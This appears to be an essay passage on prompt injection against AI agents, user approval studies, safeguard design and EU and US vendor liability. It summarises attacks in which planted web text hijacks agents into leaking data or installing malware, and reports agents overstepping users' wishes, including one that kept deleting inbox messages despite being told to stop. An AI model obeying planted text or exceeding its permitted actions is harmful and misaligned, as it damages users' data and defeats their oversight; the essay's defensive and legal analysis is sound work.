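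Johann Rehberger's essay on the "normalization of deviance" in AI describes how companies can miss this change. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA had found damaged seals after earlier flights, but those flights had ended safely, so its managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. Rehberger argues that vendors and their customers similarly "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" and drop human oversight of agents because "it worked last time" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

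This is only partly fair to Anthropic. It had done a good deal of testing before it told users that auto mode needed no isolation, so it wasn't relying on luck alone. But tests can create false confidence, as Opus 5's good results did before Gray Swan tried its stronger attacker.

Rehberger's point is also a problem for the early-release argument. Vendors learn from a release only if they find out about the failures, and hijacks can leave few traces. Willison finds it hard to get people to take the problem seriously without a high-profile incident. A year with no reported attacks could mean that the defences work or that nobody has noticed the attacks, and customers are likely to become less careful in either case.

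### Do people notice, and do they refuse?

A warning is defensible only if users can protect themselves, which researchers can test. Anthropic's finding that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests doesn't prove much by itself, because most requests are for safe commands. (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, gives 93%.) The company got better evidence from an experiment in which it planted a dangerous command and only 13.6% of testers refused it.

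According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users reject 3% of single requests, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole job. Some of the plan rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they do suggest that people read the plans.

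An approval prompt may also tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. The user had approved actions automatically in 80 reports, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. Some reports had both problems. The paper gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code is in the file, so a programmer who approves it without opening the file doesn't know what it will do.

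*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports the same habits among software practitioners, who said they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. A vendor therefore can't assume that someone who has clicked "yes" 200 times trusts the agent, because they may just want to finish their work.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. In its experiment, people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven, and 94.1% of the actions the job required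 still went ahead.

Most of them also approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach but sounds harmless. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%. This is far better than Anthropic's 13.6%, probably because there were only 18 prompts and each described the action in plain language. Overreach was also common in Yan's simulated day, whereas Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command among many safe ones. Yan's agent was also overstepping by itself, while an attacker would try to make each request look like part of the job.

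Another group in the same study set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed each action individually. They mostly chose "ask", then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Participants in every group felt they had a lot of control. So more settings can make users feel responsible without making them safer.

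Li and colleagues tested warnings more directly by having 303 people complete tasks with agents that had come under attack, often through planted text, and then asking whether anything had seemed unusual. With a single disclaimer at the start, people sensed a problem in 8.6% of cases. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious raised it only to 25.0%. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so these percentages may not be exact, but the disclaimer did worst on every measure. Only 24% of the people who got it said they had noticed it.

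The alert helped most when people could easily check the result. It raised detection from 6.3% to 40% in a cover-letter task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task. Technical professionals did no better than anyone else. People who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward if they had received the reminder or the alert. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

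A smaller study of 36 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), found the same kind of confidence in programming tasks. Participants were often very confident while missing defects that weren't obvious from the agent's output.

Older research on browsers and phones shows that warnings can work, but also that people often ignore them. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed about 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, and found that users ignored fewer than a quarter of those about malware and phishing. In a 2012 study of Android phones by Felt and other colleagues, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions that an app requested during installation. A malware warning is rare, usually correct and easy to obey, since the user can just leave the page. Most agent prompts are more like the Android permission screens, which appeared for nearly every app and which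 users could refuse only by going without the app.

Approving actions one at a time has another weakness that more careful reading won't fix. Opening a client's file and sending an email are each fine, but a hijacked agent can combine them to send the file to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a screen that shows what the next action would complete, given everything the agent has already done. People understood more and decided faster than with an ordinary log of the same evidence. They also seemed to approve fewer unsafe actions, though the study was too small to be sure.

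### Remove the hazard, guard it, then warn

Machinery designers deal with hazards in a fixed order, set out in the international standard ISO 12100. They first try to design the hazard out. If they can't, they put a guard around it, and they use warnings only for any danger that remains. A warning isn't an acceptable substitute for a guard, because it protects only people who read it and obey it every time.

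No vendor can currently eliminate a model's tendency to obey planted text, but vendors can often remove what makes that tendency dangerous. An agent that compares prices, for example, doesn't need a command line or a logged-in bank account. OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, followed something like the engineers' order, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It refused some high-risk tasks, required active supervision at sensitive sites such as email, and asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences.

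Confirmation prompts are partly guards and partly warnings. They stop the agent only until somebody clicks to approve, and that person may be tired or in a hurry. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind expects attackers to try to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

A confirmation rule also has to be part of the software, because a model may ignore an instruction to ask first. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

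A sandbox is a better safeguard than a warning because it doesn't depend on the user staying alert. It also reduces the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code when commands run automatically inside a sandbox. The remaining prompts should then get more attention. But Anthropic notes that users have to configure each new capability, and that anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

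By this standard, Anthropic was right to hand the routine checks in Claude Code to a classifier, because most people failed at them and the classifier did much better. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic said the switch was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and advised against using auto mode to replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. By the engineers' order, it would have been better to turn on a sandbox by default as well, at least for commands that don't need the network.

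A vendor's warning is hardest to defend when a small fix is available. Google could easily have removed the data-logging site from Antigravity's default list of permitted sites, so a general warning about data theft did not justify leaving it there. A warning is much easier to defend when it covers the risk that remains after such fixes.

### Who could have avoided the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a different test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). A loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, since that gives the right person a reason to take care. Whether courts would apply this test to agents is uncertain. The attacker deserves the blame, but victims can rarely find attackers, let alone make them pay.

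The vendor can nearly always prevent harm from a default setting with less effort than its users can. If 100,000 Antigravity users each spent ten minutes finding and editing the list of permitted sites, that would take more than 16,000 hours. Google could edit it once for everybody. The vendor also knows more about the attacks, and most users wouldn't know that the list needed editing.

Only users can say whether a folder contains holiday photos or medical records, and they can often choose which computer the agent runs on. If moving it to an empty machine takes two minutes, it's reasonable to expect them to do it. Calabresi's test considers what each side could have done to prevent a loss and how much trouble that would have been, so the vendor isn't responsible for every loss. The amount of trouble differs a lot between users.

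### A developer with a disposable machine

The vendors' defence is strongest when the agent runs code in a container that the developer can delete. Willison could start Anthropic's 2024 demo with a single command, which set up a container with everything the agent needed. If an attacker takes over the container, a developer who has kept passwords and real data out of it can just delete it. Such a developer understands the warning, and the precaution hardly interferes with the work.

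Outsiders are still at some risk if the container has open internet access, because an attacker could use it to send spam or attack other computers. The developer can prevent that with little effort by restricting the connection. If they leave it open, or copy in an access key for the company's servers to save time, they bear most of the responsibility.

The vendor still has to keep its specific promises. If it says the agent can't leave the container and the agent can, the developer did nothing wrong by relying on the claim.

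### An office worker with open accounts

Someone in an accounts department might have an agent that can use their mailbox, the shared drive and the company's chat. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a hijacked agent could take files, run commands, send messages in the worker's name and schedule itself to do so again. Advice to avoid financial documents doesn't help this worker, whose job is to handle them.

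A worker may not have chosen the agent they use. Their employer can limit which accounts it can access, and the vendor can choose safer defaults and isolate the files. These measures take far less effort than having the worker inspect every document for invisible text. The worker should still refuse a request that plainly makes no sense, such as one to email the payroll to an unknown address. Beyond that, the warning gives them little they can act on.

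A vendor might answer that hijacks have become rare. The Cloud Security Alliance cites Anthropic's report that about 1% of attacks succeeded against its models after mitigations, and newer models have done better in some tests. If the rate is low enough, the benefits may well justify the product. But the justification would then be the low rate, and the warning would add very little to it. The warning also doesn't protect a colleague who opens a message from the hijacked account.

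### A firm that builds the agent into its own product

Suppose a company that manages flats for landlords offers them an agent that reads tenants' emails and orders repairs. This business customer has programmers and chose the agent's tools itself, so a warning from the model's vendor is fair if it is specific enough for the programmers to design around the risk.

The firm is also in the best position to prevent most losses. It could withhold command-line access, give the agent only one mailbox and let it book only approved tradespeople, up to a fixed price. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends choosing controls action by action. Simple navigation might need only a log and a later check, while payments, deletions and messages to outsiders would need a preview or explicit approval. The vendor of a general-purpose agent can't make these choices in advance, because it doesn't know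 what a repair should cost.

The firm can't rely on warning its customers the way the vendor relies on warning the firm. Landlords don't see how the firm has set up the agent and can't change the setup, so a warning only lets them choose whether to sign up. Anthropic asks developers to inform end users and get their consent, which is better than telling them nothing. But a landlord's consent doesn't cover the tenants, whose emails the agent also reads.

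The vendor remains responsible for the model and for telling the firm how often attacks succeed. A small property company doesn't have the resources to try thousands of injections, and the vendor has already done so.

### A product that has left beta with the same warning

Anthropic took computer use out of beta on its own platform in August 2026, and the main admission in its prompt injection warning stayed almost the same. That alone isn't a fault. Chainsaws have carried warnings for decades, and this doesn't mean their manufacturers have stopped trying to make them safer. But someone using an agent may not see a prompt injection the way a chainsaw user can see the blade.

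The end of the beta removes part of the defence. Anthropic justified early release as a way to find problems while little was at stake, and it can't use that argument once it recommends the product for insurance and healthcare work. It then has to show that the agent is safe enough for those jobs with the safeguards customers will actually use.

Far fewer attacks on computer use succeeded in Anthropic's September 2026 tests than in its February tests, but the warning doesn't reflect this improvement. Anthropic already publishes the success rates elsewhere and could easily add them to the warning, along with the conditions under which it measured them.

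## Can vendors shift the liability to users by law?

In the European Union, a vendor can't use a warning or a contract to escape product liability to a consumer. But that liability doesn't cover stolen money or leaked data, two of the most likely results of a hijack. In the United States, contract terms protect vendors much better, especially when nobody is physically hurt. No court has yet decided whether a vendor must pay for harm caused by a hijacked agent.

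### What a European consumer can claim for

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. Lawyers disagreed about whether its 1985 predecessor covered software. The new directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

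The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December, so neither the old rules nor the new ones would have covered a product launched on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

Each member state must pass its own law to put the directive into effect. Germany's parliament did so in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Until Austria has a law, a consumer there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, though courts must interpret existing Austrian law in line with it where they can.

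Agents already on sale stay under the old rules unless the vendor substantially modifies them. Where product safety rules set no threshold, an update counts as substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the vendor didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and makes the product more dangerous. A 2027 update that let a chat app control the user's mouse would probably count, but switching an agent to a model that clicks more accurately might not. No court has decided how this test applies to software that changes every week.

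Only people can claim, not companies, although an insurer can take over a person's claim. They can claim for:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destroyed or corrupted data, if it isn't used for professional purposes.

The rules for mixed use are stricter for data than for property. A photographer could claim for a ruined laptop she used both at work and at home, but not for files she used for both. Even with purely personal files, she may have no financial loss to claim for if she can restore them from a backup at no cost. The new directive drops the old one's €500 threshold for property damage, which helps people whose main loss is a repair bill of a few hundred euros.

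The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or breaches of privacy. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money that the agent loses. Many of the researchers' demonstrations involved stealing data or access keys. The directive doesn't cover that kind of theft, so victims would have to rely on data protection law, a contract or ordinary negligence.

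In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Socialists and Greens wanted a new law, while a leading centre-right member said that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, was enough.

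A consumer may be able to sue several companies and can claim the full amount from any one that is liable. If a small firm builds a defective agent on another company's model, the firm is liable for the whole product, and the model's maker is also liable if the model was the defective part. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's official representative in the EU can also be liable.

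### Is an agent defective if a web page can hijack it?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, regardless of a particular buyer's fears or hopes. Courts must consider how the vendor presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and whether it meets relevant security requirements. A security vulnerability alone can make a product defective.

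Under the explanatory recitals at the start of the directive, a warning "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe". Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, and the European Union's example is a machine operator who loses concentration. This could matter for permission prompts. Most testers in Anthropic's own study approved a dangerous command, so Anthropic would find it hard to argue that it couldn't foresee inattentive users.

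Warnings can affect liability because they are part of how a vendor presents a product. A notice that an agent is only for disposable test machines could reduce what the public is entitled to expect of it. A sentence deep in the documentation would have much less effect, particularly if the advertising shows the agent sorting someone's inbox.

I think the vendor's best argument is that the public can't be entitled to perfect resistance when nobody knows how to build it. English judges have disagreed about this kind of argument under the 1985 directive. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions before hospitals could screen for the virus. The judge held that the blood was defective whether or not anyone could have avoided the risk. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, another judge thought avoidability could sometimes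 matter.

Even if the second judge is right, the argument covers only the risk that a vendor can't remove, so it doesn't excuse a vendor for failing to make its agent run downloaded programs in a sandbox.

A vendor also wouldn't gain much by arguing that the agent worked as designed. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

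The consumer still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This could be hard for someone who has only a wiped computer and no idea which page the agent read. But if the claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to hand over relevant evidence, such as its logs, and must presume a defect if the vendor does not comply. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the consumer only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

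### Can a vendor say that nobody could have known?

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company itself knew. The test covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, which for software lasts as long as the manufacturer can send updates.

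This defence covers only defects that nobody could discover, so it doesn't protect a manufacturer that knew of a defect but couldn't fix it. It looks very unlikely to succeed for prompt injection in general, since vendors describe the problem in their own documentation.

A vendor might define the defect more narrowly. It could say that it knew about prompt injection but that nobody could have discovered this particular attack, which used a trick no researcher had seen. Two courts have rejected similar arguments under the old directive, which had nearly the same defence:

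- In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a tiny crack. The producer said it couldn't have detected the crack, but the danger of cracks in reused bottles was well known, so the defence failed.
- In the English blood case, nobody could tell which bags carried the virus. The judge held that the defence was lost once people knew that some bags did.

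A new injection is rather like the crack in the bottle, because the vendor can't tell which page will fool the model but knows that some page probably will. No court has applied this reasoning to software. Member states may remove the defence for certain types of product.

Vendors would not be safer if they published no warnings, because the test depends on the knowledge available to everyone, and researchers have been publishing papers on indirect prompt injection since 2023.

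An attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the victim, but the victim's own carelessness can, for example if they ignored a security update that would have prevented the attack. A contract can't limit or exclude the vendor's liability to the victim. Anthropic's "User responsibility" passage therefore couldn't cancel a valid claim, but a vendor might use it as evidence that the user was told to check commands and was careless.

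### Security duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

Consumers can use the Product Liability Directive only after damage has occurred. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. National authorities enforce it, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act doesn't compensate victims, but a breach of it could help a consumer win a claim under the directive. Under the directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

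The act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*. Manufacturers will have to look for vulnerabilities, fix them without delay in proportion to the risk, and publish information about each one once an update is available, throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Vendors have patched vulnerabilities in several agents without telling users, which they could no longer do under these duties. Products on the market by that date are exempt from these duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later.

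One duty, in force since 11 September 2026, requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in older products. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to national security teams and ENISA rather than to the public, but the manufacturer must separately inform affected users.

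The trigger is narrow. The definition quoted by Brombach (2026) in *CRA Reporting* requires "reliable evidence that it has been abused by a malicious actor". None of the 16 agent cases described earlier would qualify, because researchers carried out the attacks to demonstrate them. A criminal's page that hijacked customers' agents would qualify if prompt injection counts as a vulnerability under the act and the vendor found out about the attack.

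The act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. From December 2027, products will have to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", meaning ones that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". It is harder to say whether prompt injection meets this narrower definition. A hijack is an event, so only the weakness that allowed it could qualify.

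A specific flaw such as the Finder exception in Claude Code would clearly meet this definition. Whether the model's general tendency to obey planted text meets it can be argued either way. Rehberger's attack on auto mode needed only a web page and a file to download, which seems practical enough to qualify. An agent that resists nearly every attempt less obviously meets the definition.

Read strictly, the rule might keep every current agent off the European market. No court has ruled on this, but I doubt that authorities will go that far, because the act ties its requirements to the manufacturer's assessment of the risks. It also requires products to limit the ways attackers can get in and to reduce the impact of an incident. An authority could therefore accept that a model sometimes follows injected instructions but reject a product that gives the model unrestricted use of the command line.

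### Which cloud services fall outside the act?

Most agents depend on a model that runs on the vendor's servers. The act covers a remote service like this if the product's manufacturer is responsible for the service's design and the product needs the service to perform one of its functions. Claude Code, for example, is a program on the user's computer that can't work without Anthropic's models, so the act probably covers both.

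The act doesn't cover cloud services that a product's manufacturer had no responsibility for developing, or websites that don't support a product's functions. Two kinds of agent may therefore escape, at least in part:

- An agent that runs entirely on the vendor's servers, which the customer reaches through an ordinary website, probably isn't a product under the act. A different EU directive on network security applies to larger cloud providers.
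- If a small firm sells a desktop agent that calls another company's model, the act covers the firm's program but probably not the model as a remote service. The firm must still deal with the risks that the model creates for its program.

In the second case, the company that could retrain the model may have no duty under this act to do so, while the firm that sells the program has the duty but can't change the model. The Product Liability Directive doesn't have this gap, because it covers software no matter how the vendor supplies it.

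### What is a beta label worth?

The Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers release unfinished software that doesn't meet its requirements, but only for the limited period needed for testing. The software must carry a visible notice stating clearly that it doesn't comply and will be available only for testing. Under the recitals, which mention alpha and beta versions, manufacturers should assess the risks before release and comply as far as possible.

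The act sets no time limit. A two-year beta might qualify if the vendor kept testing and collecting feedback throughout. But customers would have to be using it as testers, so a vendor couldn't sell it for everyday insurance work and still rely on the exception.

Anthropic's beta of computer use ended on its own platform before these duties began. Its warning about the beta's "unique risks" wouldn't have been enough under the new rules, because it mentioned neither non-compliance nor a restriction to testing. (Since developers reached computer use through a cloud service, the act might not have applied to it directly in any case.)

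A beta label gives vendors less protection under the Product Liability Directive, which has no exception for unfinished software and covers products that companies give away free as part of their business. The label is part of the product's presentation, so it could affect what people are entitled to expect, though probably less after two years and millions of users.

American law has no general category for betas either. A beta label is mostly evidence of what the vendor promised and what the user knew. It makes a claim that the vendor broke a promise harder to win, but it doesn't give the vendor immunity.

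### Contract terms in the United States

An American consumer's claim usually starts with the terms they accepted at sign-up. Under its December 2024 terms, OpenAI provides its services "as is", a phrase that generally removes the implied promise that a product is fit for ordinary use. The terms also limit OpenAI's total liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025 also include the words "as is" and limit its liability to the greater of $100 or six months' payments.

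Under these limits, a customer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. The customer would first have to show that the vendor had broken an obligation, which is difficult when the vendor has promised so little.

Courts can refuse to enforce extremely unfair terms. A few states, including Massachusetts, also restrict "as is" sales of consumer goods, but it is often unclear whether an online service counts as goods. OpenAI's terms send most disputes with American consumers to private arbitration, which is one reason courts may take a long time to answer these questions.

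The terms bind only the people who accepted them, so the liability limit shouldn't apply to a claim by, say, a tenant whose details leak through a landlord's AI agent. The tenant would still need a legal ground other than the contract to sue.

### Product liability and security claims in the United States

A consumer without a useful contract claim could sue the vendor for a badly designed product, and American product law on warnings is fairly favourable to users. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary that many courts follow at least in part, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out makes the product unreasonably dangerous. It adds that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design".

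A consumer's lawyer would point to safeguards the vendor could have used, such as a sandbox that was switched off by default or a rule against running downloaded programs. The vendor would answer that these make the agent less useful, and the court would have to weigh that loss against the risk. The moral argument about warnings is similar, but in court the consumer would also have to pay for expert witnesses.

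One obstacle is that product liability law developed around physical objects, and courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design, but this was an early ruling by a single trial court.

The other obstacle is the economic loss rule. Someone who has lost only money usually can't sue a manufacturer for negligence or a defective product and has to rely on the contract. The Supreme Court explained the reasoning in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a shipping case about turbines that had damaged only themselves. Most states have a similar rule, with exceptions for injuries and for damage to other property.

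Courts might disagree about whether deleted files are "other property", as two insurance cases show. In 2000, a federal court in Arizona decided that a company had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped programming from its computers' memory. In 2003, a federal appeals court held that data and software weren't tangible property, in a case about AOL software that had allegedly disrupted customers' computers. Neither court decided what a software maker owes its users.

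If a hijack injures someone, the vendor's terms matter much less. Under the *Restatement*, a contract can't bar an otherwise valid product claim for harm to a person. The European ban on such terms also protects private property and data.

Regulators can act even when consumers can't. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive security claims, as it did in 2020 when it accused Zoom of falsely advertising end-to-end encryption for its video calls. A frank warning helps a vendor because it's hard to accuse a company of hiding a risk it described. Specific promises are riskier because a regulator could test them. One example is Anthropic's former claim of "a clear security boundary" in Claude Code.

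The FTC can also act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the benefits. A warning is a weaker defense against this charge if users can't see the attack. But since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the FTC can no longer use its main method of recovering consumers' money through the courts, so a victory might change the product without compensating anyone.

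### A family's deleted photos

Suppose a father buys a desktop agent that first goes on sale in February 2027. He keeps the recommended settings and asks it to find a campsite. One web page contains an instruction to install a "booking tool". The agent installs it, but the tool is malware and deletes 15 years of family photos. He has no backup, and a data recovery firm charges him 900 euros or dollars to recover half of the photos.

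If he lives in Munich, he has a good claim in theory. The new rules cover the agent, and the files were private. The vendor's terms can't exclude its liability, the attacker's role doesn't reduce it, and the vendor can't plausibly claim that prompt injection was unknown. The main dispute would be whether the agent was defective. He would argue that the public expects an agent not to install a stranger's program while searching for a campsite, and that the vendor could have blocked the installation outside the model. The vendor might reply that he should have kept a backup, and a court could reduce the award if it agreed.

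He would probably recover all or part of the €900. The permanently lost photos are harder to value. The directive leaves compensation for non-material loss to national law, and German law mostly reserves it for cases such as injury.

If he lives in the United States, the vendor would first rely on its terms. He has paid perhaps $140 by the time of the attack, so even if he won, a liability limit like OpenAI's would leave him at least $760 short of his $900 loss. To avoid the limit, he would have to persuade a court that the agent is a product, that the photos are property and that the limit doesn't apply to his claim, and few lawyers would take on that case for $900.

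The results change a good deal with the type of loss:

| What the hijack does | EU Product Liability Directive | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes private files | Recovery costs are covered if the agent was defective | The contract limit probably applies; courts haven't settled whether data is property |
| Deletes files also used for work | Not covered | The same as for private files |
| Transfers money out of a bank account | Not covered; payment law may help | A product claim would probably fail; banking law may help |
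| Leaks private photos | Not covered; data protection law may help | Depends on the contract and on state privacy law |
| Injures someone, for example by tampering with a heating system | Covered if the agent was defective | A product claim is possible, and contract terms generally can't bar it |

Even in Munich, many people wouldn't go to court over €900. But the same page could hijack thousands of agents, and EU law allows consumer organisations to sue on behalf of a group. If 5,000 families each lost €900, the total would be €4.5 million, enough to make a test case worthwhile.
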